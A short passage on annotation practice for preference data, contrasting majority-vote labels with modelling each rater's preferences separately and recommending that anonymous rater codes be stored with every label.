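The alternative is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and then decide how to combine them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and others in which models that kept individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority votes on subjective tasks. Public preference datasets don't reliably include rater identities, so a team that wants this option has to store an anonymous rater code with every label from the start.
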